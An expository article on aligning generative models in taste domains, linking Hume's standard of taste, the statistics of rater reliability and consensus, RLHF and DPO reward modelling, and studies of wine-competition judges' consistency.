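# Aligning models in taste domains where expert human judges are unreliable

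## Taste judgements and how they are used to train models

A taste domain is a field, such as wine, fiction, images or music, in which human appreciation determines quality and no independent test of correctness exists. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build models that write stories, make pictures and compose songs, and to improve those models they need a way to tell good work from bad. They usually collect people's verdicts on a model's outputs, train the model to earn better ones, and collect more verdicts afterwards to check whether the training worked. Unreliable judges therefore distort both the training and the check, and in taste domains even experts can be quite unreliable.

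In mathematics and programming, a model's work can be checked automatically. A program runs the model's code against tests, or compares its answer with the known one, and the model learns from the result, "correct" or "incorrect". *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on training models to write stories, credits much of the recent progress in those two fields to automatic checking, and contrasts them with writing, which has no standard solution.

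The border between the two kinds of field is not sharp. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, count a domain as creative when a field of people (editors, juries, voters) decides what a work is worth. Software partly qualifies, because a person decides whether to accept a proposed change. Using 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, Spangher and colleagues estimated that written criteria and executable checks could capture at least 85% of people's preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. A model trained directly on the texts and judgements could predict the rest. So a developer who wants good fiction cannot simply replace human judges with written criteria and checks.

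The judges are also hard to check. Olivier Sibony, who worked with Daniel Kahneman on errors in professional judgement, told McKinsey Quarterly that when two doctors reach different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. The same is not necessarily true of two critics who disagree about a novel. Barry Smith's *Getting More Out of Wine* (2019) describes a similar difficulty with averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of a bull, the average guess tends to land near the true weight, which a scale can confirm. But when people report how much they like a wine, and every liking is equally valid, it is hard to see what true value the average could approach.

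Smith himself rejects the premise. He separates liking from quality and regards tasters as imperfect instruments that measure something real. His example is the 2003 Château Pavie, on which the critics Robert Parker and Jancis Robinson disagreed. Parker scored it in the high nineties, while Robinson rated it as flawed. They disagreed much less about the wine's traits (ripe, jammy fruit and high alcohol) than about whether it should have them.

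### Hume's standard of taste

Expert panels still rely on an answer that the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume argues that some tastes must be better than others, because nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He is responding to the sceptical position that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people may feel differently about one poem without any of them being mistaken. Hume then asks what makes one taste better than another.

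Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The others laugh at them. When someone empties the cask, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

In Hume's story, one kinsman tasted leather in the wine and the other tasted iron. An organiser who scored them on agreement about the flaw would have marked both down, though each had correctly detected half of it. Emptying the cask proved them right, because there was a key on a leather thong at the bottom. A novel or a song allows no such physical check, so Hume relies instead on general rules drawn from works that have pleased readers across many ages and nations. He adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as fine if the cask had stayed full, but harder to prove.

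For Hume, a true critic has good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and "the joint verdict of such, wherever they are to be found" is the standard of taste. Wine competitions and literary juries do the same when they choose qualified people and pool their verdicts. Hume also asks for a suitable time and place, a calm mind, and more than one reading, because hurried thought during the first reading confuses the feeling.

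The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* gives the standard objection that Hume's account is circular, because it defines the best works as those that true critics endorse and true critics as those who endorse the best works. Identifying critics by Hume's five marks avoids the circle but starts a regress, since someone must then judge whether a critic's perception is delicate enough. Hume replies that these are questions of fact, which people can argue over with evidence like any others. His reply seems right, though limited, and researchers treat the question in roughly this way when they test judges.

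It is harder to say whether Hume's true critics would agree with one another. Some interpreters take them to be ideal figures who never differ, but Hume's text allows two blameless sources of difference, temperament and the customs of one's time and country. As an example of temperament, a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. When two panellists disagree, a single set of scores does not show whether one is a bad judge or both are good judges with different temperaments.

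### Reliability, consensus and validity

Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, treats reliability and consensus as necessary for expertise. Reliability is how closely one judge's repeated ratings of the same items match, and consensus is how closely different judges' ratings of the same items match. Researchers usually report both as correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between two sets of scores and 0 means no linear relation.

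Suppose that Anna and Ben each score four wines out of ten, and then score the same wines again without knowing it.

| Wine | Anna, first tasting | Anna, second tasting | Ben, first tasting | Ben, second tasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Anna's two columns correlate at 0.8, as do Ben's, so both judges are fairly reliable. But the correlation between Anna's and Ben's scores is exactly 0 at each tasting, so they have no consensus.

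Validity is whether a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose the organisers want to reward balance, but Anna's scores rise with the sugar in the wine. Her reliability stays high because the sugar does not change between tastings. If the organisers replace Ben with five people who also prefer sweet wine, consensus rises too, but the panel still rewards sugar rather than balance. The organisers can calculate reliability and consensus from the score sheets, but they need outside evidence to check validity, and a taste domain offers at best partial checks, like the key in the cask.

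Real judgements show the same gap between how consistent people are with themselves and how much they agree with each other. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, their ratings matched their own earlier ones at 0.87 and other people's at 0.79. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, which means that much of the stable part of a person's dominance ratings was particular to that person.

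### What a rating contains

It helps to write a single rating as a sum:

rating = shared taste + personal taste + context bias + occasion noise

Shared taste is the part of a score on which judges agree. Personal taste differs between judges but is stable for each judge. Context bias is a systematic shift caused by the setting, such as the order of tasting, the label or the length of a text, rather than the quality of the item. Occasion noise is random variation in one judge's ratings of the same item at different times. The formula omits a judge's general generosity because it shifts all of that judge's scores equally and doesn't change their ranking.

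Researchers can estimate the sizes of most of these parts by having each judge rate everything twice. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, then rated them again a week later. Half of the women rated according to their own taste, and half guessed at other people's. Among those who used their own taste, shared taste accounted for about 16% of the variance in the artwork ratings and personal taste for about 47%. Another 23% was error, the closest measure of occasion noise in this design. For faces, shared taste accounted for 45% and personal taste for 26%. The design has no term for context bias, so a distortion that favoured the same pictures for every judge would be counted in the 16% credited to shared taste.

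Averaging the judgements of many judges largely cancels personal tastes and occasion noise, and the variance each contributes to the average is inversely proportional to the number of judges. Shared taste remains, as does any context bias that affects all the judges in the same way. If every judge tastes the sweet wine last, or sees the same price on the label, the average will contain the resulting error however many judges there are. Giving each judge a different random order allows averaging to remove the part of the bias that comes from tasting order.

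Agreement rises quickly as more judges are averaged. For abstract art, the variances that Leder and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.19 between two single judges, 0.70 between the averages of two panels of ten, and 0.92 between the averages of two panels of 48. These are close to the measured figures, which were about 0.20 for pairs of judges and 0.92 for the reliability of the group average. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments on pop singers. Listeners agreed very little about which singers they liked, but the average ratings of a German and an American group correlated highly.

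Averaging ratings treats differences in personal taste as error, which is appropriate only for some purposes. Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability and adds that variability is sometimes welcome. A competition that must award one gold medal has reason to average out its judges' personal preferences, but a reader looking for a book to enjoy has no reason to discount her own. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In one sample, 28% of the people rating artworks leaned the opposite way from the population on the axis from abstract to figurative, though the share was much smaller when different people rated the same works. For people who lean the opposite way, the average does not even indicate which end of the axis they prefer. The choice of panel also matters, because averaging does not remove a preference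 that all the members happen to share, and that preference will be mistaken for one that people in general share.

### From verdicts to a trained model

The usual way to train a model on taste judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method arose for problems whose goals are hard to specify, and it starts from a language model that can already follow instructions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

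Developers begin by collecting preference pairs. A person sees two outputs for the same request, perhaps two short stories, and picks the better one. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on creative writing, favors comparisons over single scores because they fit human intuition better and vary less with the difficulty of the request. Comparisons also make a judge's generosity irrelevant, since a lenient judge and a harsh one can pick the same winner. But Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a judge may weigh several qualities at once, while the record holds only which output won.

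The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how well people will like an output. It gives each output a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability to 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the scores rank outputs but don't measure whether any of them is good.

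Next, the language model writes many outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, which is why developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that this trade-off between reward and drift has an exact solution. The ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an output's odds against a rival by 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so small errors in the reward model can matter a great deal. There are far too many possible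 texts to compute the solution directly, so the algorithms approximate it by sampling.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO inverts the exact solution, so that instead of deriving the ideal model from a reward, it derives a reward from the model. An output's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training, plus a term that is the same for both outputs in a pair and cancels. Developers put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the pairs. This removes a training stage but depends just as much on human verdicts, and it leaves developers without a separate scorer to inspect and reuse.

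The last step is evaluation, which in a taste domain also relies on people's judgements. People compare the new model's outputs with those of the old model or a competitor, and the developers count how often the new model wins. If the evaluators share a bias with the judges who supplied the training data, the count will show an improvement whether or not the outputs got better.

The Bradley-Terry formula has one score per output and no separate terms for the four parts of a rating. Suppose half of the readers love the first story and the other half love the second. The two stories get equal scores, just as they would if every reader had tossed a coin. But if readers share a bias toward longer stories, the longer story wins a steady majority, and the reward model learns to score length as merit. Judges may also contradict themselves, as wine judges often do when they unknowingly taste the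 same wine twice. Their inconsistency sets an agreement ceiling, which is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach against their labels.

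## Wine judges tested with repeated samples

An organiser can measure how consistently a judge scores by using blind replicates, which means serving the same item more than once without telling the judge. Wine suits this method unusually well because one bottle fills several identical glasses, and a taster is unlikely to recognise a repeated wine in a line of thirty. A reader, by contrast, usually recognises a repeated short story by the end of the first paragraph.

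### The California State Fair experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind ran at the California State Fair's wine competition from 2005 to 2008. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges each year. Each panel of four judges received a flight (a series of wines served together) of 30 wines. Four of the wines were secretly served three times, always from the same bottle, so differences between bottles could not explain differences between a wine's scores.

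*A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating* (Bodington, 2022) describes how judges at the Fair rate each wine on their own, then discuss it with the panel and rate it again. Hodgson used only the first scores. A persuasive colleague could have influenced the second scores and made a judge look more or less consistent than she was.

The Fair's medals have pluses and minuses and correspond to points on a scale that in practice runs from about 80 to 100. Hodgson calculated the standard deviation of each judge's three scores for the same wine, pooled across that judge's wines. The median judge had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, two scores that such a judge gives the same wine will differ by about 4 points on average, and by 10 points or more about one time in twenty. Scott Alexander, in *Is Wine Fake?* (2022), equates the 4 points with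 the difference between a Silver− and a Silver+.

About 10% of the judges kept all three scores for each wine within a single medal band. Another 10% or so gave the same wine scores that ranged from Bronze to Gold or wider.

Judges gave identical scores to repeated samples of the same wine about 18% of the time, mostly when they rejected the wine, and Hodgson concludes that judges are more consistent about what they dislike than about what they like. If so, expert verdicts are least reliable for distinguishing good work from excellent work, which is a problem for anyone using them to improve work that is already good. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, however, because every wine too poor for a Bronze gets the same score. A judge who found a wine dull in the first glass and undrinkable in the third would appear consistent.

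Hodgson also tested whether each panel's scores depended on the wines alone. He used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores into parts due to the wines, the judges and chance, and tests whether the effects of the wines and judges are larger than chance would produce. In 30 of the 65 panels, the wine was the only significant factor. In the other 35, either another factor was also significant or the wine was not. This test is demanding, since a panel can fail it just because one judge gives higher scores than the others.

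*Context and cross-section data improve analyses of wine ratings* (Bodington, 2024) sorted 1,599 of the Fair's triplicates by the ratings they contained. This larger collection gives a better idea of how informative a single medal is. Ranks run from 1 for a Gold+ to 10 for no award, with a plain Gold at 2, a Silver at 5 and a Bronze at 8. A triplicate with different ratings counts in more than one row.

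| Triplicates that include at least one... | Number | Average rank of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 486 | 5.0 |
| Silver | 557 | 6.0 |
| Bronze | 708 | 6.9 |
| No award | 736 | 7.6 |
| All triplicates | 1,599 | 6.5 |

When a judge gave a wine a Gold, her three ratings of it averaged a Silver, or 5.0 on a scale where lower is better. That average includes the Gold, so the other glasses did worse. Any triplicate with two or three Golds must average better than 5.0, whatever the third glass received. So where a judge gave exactly one Gold, the other two glasses averaged 6.5 or worse, which is no better than the average for the whole collection. A Gold may still carry information, because this calculation leaves out the judges who repeated their Gold.

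The row for rejected wines is harder to reconcile with Hodgson's finding. Triplicates with at least one rejection averaged 7.6, slightly better than a Bronze. If many of them were three rejections, the rest must have averaged even better, so many judges who rejected a wine also gave it a respectable medal.

### Whether some judges are dependably consistent

The claim that no judge is dependably consistent rests on 26 judges whom Hodgson could follow from one year to the next. The correlation between the spread of a judge's scores on repeated samples in one year and in the next was −0.01, so a judge's consistency in one year did not predict consistency in the next. If the same tenth of the judges had been consistent every year, a competition could have kept only them.

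The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Three scores for one wine give two independent pieces of information (degrees of freedom) about a judge's spread, because calculating their average uses up one. Four triplicates therefore give only eight. If every judge at the Fair had a true standard deviation of exactly 3.6 points, the estimates for 95% of them would still range from 1.9 to 5.3. The lowest tenth of estimates would be below 2.4 points, and the highest tenth above 4.6. Some judges would therefore appear much more consistent than others by chance alone, and different judges would appear the most and least consistent the following year.

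We would expect a correlation near zero if all judges were equally noisy, but moderate differences between them could also produce one. With 26 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.38. Each judge's spread is also estimated imprecisely, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Suppose the true spreads never changed and had a standard deviation of 20% of their average, so that a fairly steady judge had a spread of 2.9 points and a fairly erratic one 4.3. The expected correlation would still be only about 0.37, just inside the interval. Much larger stable differences are hard to reconcile with the data. It seems fair to conclude that no large group of judges was far more consistent than the rest year after year, but not that all the judges were equally consistent.

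In *The latent distribution of a rating observed*, Bodington (2022) modelled the ratings that 72 of the Fair's judges gave to blind triplicates. The spread depended on both the judge and the wine, so some wines are harder to rate consistently than others. Bodington also reports that about 10% of the Fair's judges give ratings indistinguishable from random ones, although a judge who gave few ratings can get this result without guessing.

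Identifying the consistent judges would take far more tasting than competitions usually arrange. Measuring the spread in one judge's repeat scores to within about 20% either way would take about 48 degrees of freedom, so the judge would have to taste 24 wines three times each, or 72 glasses. An organiser who dismisses judges after four triplicates will dismiss many who were just unlucky. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who screens human raters with a few repeated items.

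### Comparison with chance

Judges can be inconsistent and still do much better than guessing. Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four tastings that included replicates and found that judges tend to rate replicates closer together than chance would explain. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds within two ranks. Among the 72 judges at the Fair, the average standard deviation was 1.3 steps on the ten-step scale, compared with 2.9 for ratings picked at random.

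That comparison makes the judges look better than it should, because few people use the whole scale. Someone who picked at random among four neighbouring ratings, without tasting the wine, would have a standard deviation of 1.1 and look more consistent than the average judge. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, raises a version of this problem. Judges may expect most wines in a competition to be good, since producers tend to enter their better ones, and so cluster their scores in the range for good quality. A fair test has to check that a judge distinguishes between different wines as well as scoring the same wine consistently.

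For *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (2008), Gawel and Godden collected scores over 15 years from 571 people who took an advanced tasting course at the Australian Wine Research Institute. Three quarters were winemakers, and the rest were traders, researchers and journalists. The organisers hid duplicate wines in large flights of familiar styles, and the tasters scored each wine for overall quality on a 20-point scale. The tasters knew their performance was being assessed, but not which wines were duplicates.

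The study used several measures because a judge can be consistent by one measure but not by another. If a taster scores every wine two points lower the second time, her two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so she is reliable in the sense used here, but some wines may have lost a medal. The correlation matters more to someone who only wants to know which wine she prefers, while the absolute difference in scores matters more to a competition with fixed medal thresholds.

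The mean reliability was 0.45 for red wines and 0.35 for whites. Two thirds of the tasters showed statistically significant reliability on reds, but only half did on whites. Most tasters were consistent in absolute terms, and they generally gave different wines clearly different scores, so their consistency did not come merely from scoring everything near the middle of the scale. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters did better on reds because they could use depth of colour, which tends to go with flavour, as a cue. If so, some of the extra reliability came from looking at the wine and may not have made the scores more valid.

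### Comparison with other professions

Ashton's 2012 review puts the mean reliability of experienced wine judges at about 0.50. The averages for six other professional fields ranged from 0.70 to 0.91.

A reliability of 0.50 means that half of the variance in a judge's scores is stable and half is noise. Developers usually collect verdicts as choices between two items, and reliability is easier to picture in that form. If scores and errors follow bell curves, a judge with a reliability of 0.50 who compares two randomly chosen wines on two occasions will prefer the same one both times in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 75% at a reliability of 0.70 and 86% at 0.91. Gawel and Godden's average taster would repeat about 65% of choices between reds and 61% of those between whites.

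The gap between wine and the other fields looks real, but its size is uncertain. The correlation between repeated judgments depends on how much the items differ as well as how consistent the judge is. It is easier for a doctor to be reliable with patients who range from healthy to gravely ill than for a taster with eight competent Chardonnays. Memory may also help someone re-reading a distinctive case, but it helps very little with an unlabelled glass.

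Most of the noise in wine judges' quality scores seems to be present within a single sitting. Brien and colleagues compared same-day and next-day repeats as early as 1987. Wine Gourd's *Are the quality scores from repeat tastings correlated?* (2018) compares several published studies with the blogger's own results. Less than half of the variation in quality scores was reproducible, whether people retasted the wines on the same day, in the same week or in the same year. A judge's palate and mood might change overnight, but retesting on another day would probably not remove most of the noise.

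### What a single score tells

Competitions rarely pour replicates. They normally serve each wine once to each judge, and so see one draw from the range of scores that this judge might have given to this wine. Bodington has proposed a way to estimate that range from very little data. He looks for the distribution p that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(1 / (1 + n)) × I(u, p) + (n / (1 + n)) × I(q, p)

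Here n is the number of times the judge has rated the wine, u is the distribution in which every possible rating is equally likely, and q is the distribution of the ratings she gave. I is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly p predicts another distribution: I(q, p) = −Σ q(x) ln p(x), summed over all possible ratings x.

With no ratings, the distribution treats every rating as equally likely, and as ratings accumulate it approaches the frequencies in the data. With one rating on a ten-step scale, the two terms have equal weight, so the judge's rating gets a probability of 0.55 and each of the other nine gets 0.05. Bodington considers this too spiky to be credible, because repeat ratings tend to fall near the first one, and he prefers a bell-like shape. In the 2024 version, he also replaces u with an estimate that draws on the other judges and gives more weight to those whose scores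 predict this judge's scores well.

He tested the method on a tasting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, where 15 judges scored two flights of eight wines, each with one wine in triplicate. One judge gave three glasses of the same Pinotage 70, 75 and 80 points. Someone who saw only the 70 could not have known that the same judge had also given the wine 75 and 80.

Across all 90 triplicate scores, taking each score at face value produced an average squared error of 0.971. The original method reduced it to 0.006, and adding the other judges' scores reduced it to 0.003. Bodington describes this as an improvement of more than 99%, but the starting point was close to the worst possible prediction, because it treated one of 51 possible scores as certain. By a rough calculation, ignoring the judge's score and treating all 51 as equally likely would already reduce the error to about 0.02. The drop from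 0.006 to 0.003 is more informative, because it means that the other judges' scores help predict how a judge would score another glass of the same wine.

Competitions mostly ignore this uncertainty when they award medals. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025) point out in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* that competitions use fixed thresholds without checking whether the differences between scores are statistically significant. A wine with 89 points can miss a medal that a wine with 90 receives, even though a one-point difference means almost nothing for a single judge with Hodgson's median spread.

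Some organisations have begun to check repeatability routinely. *Enhancing Wine Sensory Evaluation* (2026), a report for the commission that regulates Portugal's Vinho Verde region, includes a script that measures how well tasters repeat their scores across tests and how far their scores are from the panel's median.

### The defence of wine expertise

Professional wine judges have several explanations for these results, including fatigue. A judge at a large competition may taste 150 wines in a day, which is a poor way to test anyone's palate. Sensory scientists limit the number of samples in a session and are much more rigorous than most wine professionals, according to Wine Anorak's *When we taste wine, how accurate are our perceptions?* (2023). Bodington adds that fatigue, the lingering taste of the previous wine, contact with air and changes in temperature can all make identical pours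 taste different. So some of what a replicate test records as occasion noise may be context bias caused by a glass's place in the tasting order.

This is a good reason not to treat Hodgson's 3.6 points as the limit of human tasting ability, but it is a weaker defence of the medals. Hodgson's judges tasted all three glasses in one flight, so the test did not compare a rested palate with a tired one. Competitions also award medals under these same conditions, and the score a rested judge would have given is no use to a buyer looking at a medal.

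A more technical objection is that competition wines vary too little in quality. Producers seldom enter their worst wines, and telling 30 decent wines apart is much harder than telling good wine from bad. The objection is sound for correlations. Suppose a judge is equally consistent in every set of wines, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points between repeat scores of the same wine. If her stable opinions of the wines also vary with a standard deviation of 3.6, her reliability is 0.50. It rises to 0.80 in a more varied set, where her opinions vary by 7.2, and falls to 0.20 in a set of very similar wines, where they vary by 1.8.

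So the range of wines could account for part of the gap between Ashton's 0.50 and the figures for other professions. It explains much less of Hodgson's main result, because he measured the spread of repeat scores directly, in points. A judge who can't tell two similar wines apart should still give the same wine about the same score.

Alexander makes what seems to be the best case for the experts by separating the ability to identify a wine from the ability to score it. Candidates for the Master Sommelier diploma taste six wines blind and must name the grape, the year and the origin. About 92% fail, but the criteria are so strict that luck cannot explain those who pass. The examiners do not publish detailed results, but results from the annual match between the Oxford and Cambridge tasting teams are public. In 2017, the top scorers identified both the grape and the country for four of the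 six wines. Tasters who did well on the reds tended to do well on the whites too, which suggests a stable skill. Nobody has shown comparable stability in the scores of the State Fair judges.

Feedback is one possible reason for the difference. A taster who mistakes a Grenache for a Pinot Noir can learn from the error when someone uncovers the label, but a judge never finds out that she gave a Silver to a wine she would have given a Gold ten minutes later. If this is right, years of practice would improve tasters' perception of flavours much more than the consistency of their scores, and a person's success in identifying wines would be weak evidence about the quality of her scores.

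There is some evidence that experts' scores are not purely random. Alexander cites an analysis by Goldstein and colleagues of 6,175 blind tastings, in which ordinary drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Experts rated a wine that cost ten times as much about seven points higher on a 100-point scale, although the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Price is a poor measure of quality, so even a significant result would only show that experts' preferences partly match market prices.

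Tim Atkin, a wine critic who discloses that he co-chairs the International Wine Challenge, argues that experienced judges usually agree on a wine's merits, even when they would not choose to drink it themselves. His evidence is a test at Mundus Vini, a large German competition. According to Wine Business International's *Does cultural background influence wine judging?*, the competition's organiser, Christian Wolf, set up eight special juries in 2019, including one each of women, men, sommeliers and wine writers. He served the same flights to more than one jury. The juries' scores were very close, whatever the members' age, sex or nationality. Wolf attributes this to the competition's scoring form, but Atkin, who thinks the form is a joke, credits the judges.

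The test doesn't contradict Hodgson, because it compared juries of six or seven people and didn't measure whether one person would repeat a score. If each of seven judges has a standard deviation of 3.6 points from one glass to the next, the average of their scores has a standard deviation of only 1.4. Occasion noise alone would make two such juries differ by about 1.5 points on a typical wine, which most people would call very close. Differences in personal taste should push the juries further apart, unless the members' preferences balance out or were similar to begin with.

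## How far judges agree with one another

The juries at Mundus Vini all tasted at one competition and filled in the same form. When producers send the same wine to several competitions, as they often do, the results agree much less. Hodgson (2009) compared the results of 4,167 wines at 13 US competitions and found an average correlation of 0.11 between pairs of competitions. If the results followed bell curves, two competitions would rank the same one of two randomly chosen wines higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

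Of the 375 wines that entered five competitions, 106 won a Gold, and 20 of those (19%) won a second. Hodgson compared counts like these with a model in which every entry has the same chance of a Gold, which Meyer gives as about 9% in *Fun With Statistics*. Under that model, 18% of the wines that won a Gold from five entries would win another. Hodgson concludes that Golds at different competitions are statistically independent, meaning that winning one does not raise a wine's chance of winning the next.

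It is probably too strong to conclude that the Golds were awarded purely by chance. Suppose half of the 375 wines were better and had a 14% chance of a Gold at each competition, while the others had a 4% chance. About 30 wines would win two or more Golds, compared with 25 if every wine had a 9% chance, and luck could easily hide a difference of five. Hodgson also had data on many more wines than these 375, and his average correlation is above zero, which suggests that quality had some influence.

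Another of his figures makes competitions seem to disagree more than they do, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail. Among 2,440 wines that entered more than three competitions, 47% won a Gold somewhere, and 84% of those winners got no award from at least one other competition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, about 75% of the Gold winners with five entries got no award from at least one of the other four competitions. That would happen if each of the four independently rejected 29% of these wines, which is still a high rate for wines that had won a Gold elsewhere.

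Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, called the idea that everything is chance "hogwash" and pointed to his judges' skill. Joe Roberts, a wine educator and blogger, had a better objection. He told the newspaper that contests differ in their design and in their judges' skill, so a meaningful Gold from a good contest can look random in the pooled data. Hodgson's average cannot rule out a few good contests. Thirteen competitions make 78 pairs, and if three excellent competitions correlated at 0.70 with one another, the other 75 pairs would still average only 0.09. Roberts conceded, though, that buyers have nowhere to find out which contests are good.

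### Agreement between individual judges

Ashton's 2012 review put the mean reliability of experienced wine judges at about 0.50 and their mean consensus at 0.34. Given a random pair of wines, two such judges would choose the same one about 61% of the time, only slightly less often than a single judge would repeat her own choice (about 67%).

Judges who agree this weakly should still produce panels that agree fairly well. If any two judges correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k judges correlate at:

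kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.34 and four judges on each panel, the result is 0.67, far above the 0.11 that Hodgson found between competitions. Something besides ordinary disagreement between judges must have lowered his figure. The wines in Ashton's studies may have varied more in quality, and medals record less detail than scores. Hodgson suggested that the samples wineries sent to different competitions might not have been uniform. De Nicolò and Dubois distinguish two risks, one from a wine's jury and the way its scores are combined, and the other from inconsistent standards across competitions. Inconsistent standards would lower the correlation only if competitions rewarded different things, because it would not fall if one competition were just stricter than another.

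Agreement between judges can vary within a single wine tasting. At the 1976 Judgment of Paris, nine judges scored French and Californian wines blind, and the two organisers also scored them. Bodington (2025), in *Wine Stars & Bars*, calculated the correlations between their scores for the ten whites. The average is 0.54 among the nine judges and 0.44 over all 55 pairs when the organisers are included.

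Bodington also reports a Kendall's W of 0.43. This measure of agreement between rankings runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the judges ranked the wines identically. A value of 0.43 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.37, close to Ashton's mean. The judges discussed the wines while scoring them, so they might have agreed less if they had scored independently. Two of the judges gave scores that correlated at 1.00 to two decimal places.

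The same judges disagreed badly about some of the reds. Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno (2020) give the example of the Californian wine Clos du Val, which received 16.5 out of 20 from Christian Vanneque, 5 from Aubert de Villaine and 2 from Odette Kahn. Yet Vanneque's and Kahn's scores for the whites had correlated at 0.67.

*Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) used the scores of 54 judges on 2,811 wines in a commercial competition to measure how well the other judges' scores predicted each judge's own. Most of the correlations were strong and positive, but about 10% of the judges looked no different from random scorers. Bodington (2025) adapts the Turing test to such judges. He argues that if nobody can tell a judge's scores from those of a random number generator, we can describe the judge as one and should give her no influence on the results.

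A judge whose scores can't be predicted from her colleagues' scores could be guessing, or she could have steady but unusual tastes. Blind replicates would distinguish the two, because a judge with steady tastes would repeat her scores. An organiser who removes such a judge makes the panel more uniform without making its members any more reliable.

### Dividing a score into taste and noise

Reliability and consensus together allow us to estimate the parts of a rating. When one judge scores the same wine twice, her shared taste and personal taste both carry over, while occasion noise does not. When two judges score it, only shared taste is common to them. If the total variance of a judge's scores is 1, then:

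shared taste = consensus

personal taste = reliability − consensus

occasion noise = 1 − reliability

The table applies this to Ashton's two averages and to the one wine study that measured both reliability and consensus.

| Source of the figures | Reliability | Consensus | Shared taste | Personal taste | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from Ashton's review | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
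| The study that measured both | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Noise makes up about three quarters of the variance that judges do not share in the first row, and slightly less than half in the second. The rest is personal taste. Without the noise, two judges' opinions would correlate at 0.68 in the first row and 0.56 in the second.

The first row is less secure than the second because its averages come from different sets of studies. If the wines in the reliability studies were more alike than those in the consensus studies, the first row would understate reliability, and the subtraction would understate personal taste. If reliability were 0.60 for the wines in the consensus studies, the estimate of personal taste would rise from 0.16 to 0.26. The second row avoids this problem but comes from a single study.

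Both rows also assume that the three parts have the same relative sizes for every judge, and that neither noise nor personal taste is correlated between judges. If judges trained at the same school share a fashion, the calculation counts it as shared taste, as it does any context bias that affects all the judges. A bias that affects a single judge at both tastings is counted as her personal taste, and one that changes between tastings is counted as noise.

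### Faces, landscapes and paintings

Researchers who study beauty have also separated shared taste from private taste. Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argues that experts on facial attractiveness had misread a statistic called Cronbach's alpha and so gave the impression that people largely share one standard of beauty. He ran three experiments with different sets of faces and raters to measure how much taste is shared. According to Bruder and colleagues, he found that only about half of the stable variance was shared, and that the proportion depended considerably on how varied the faces were.

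Honekopp's measure, the beholder index, is personal taste divided by the sum of personal and shared taste. It leaves out noise, so it measures how much of people's settled opinion is personal. The index can also be calculated for wine, for the artworks and faces that Leder and colleagues studied, and for the trait ratings in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*.

| What people judged | Personal taste as a share of stable variance |
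|---|---|
| Gender of unfamiliar faces | 9% |
| Wine, from Ashton's averages | 32% |
| Attractiveness of male faces | 37% |
| Dominance of unfamiliar faces | 40% |
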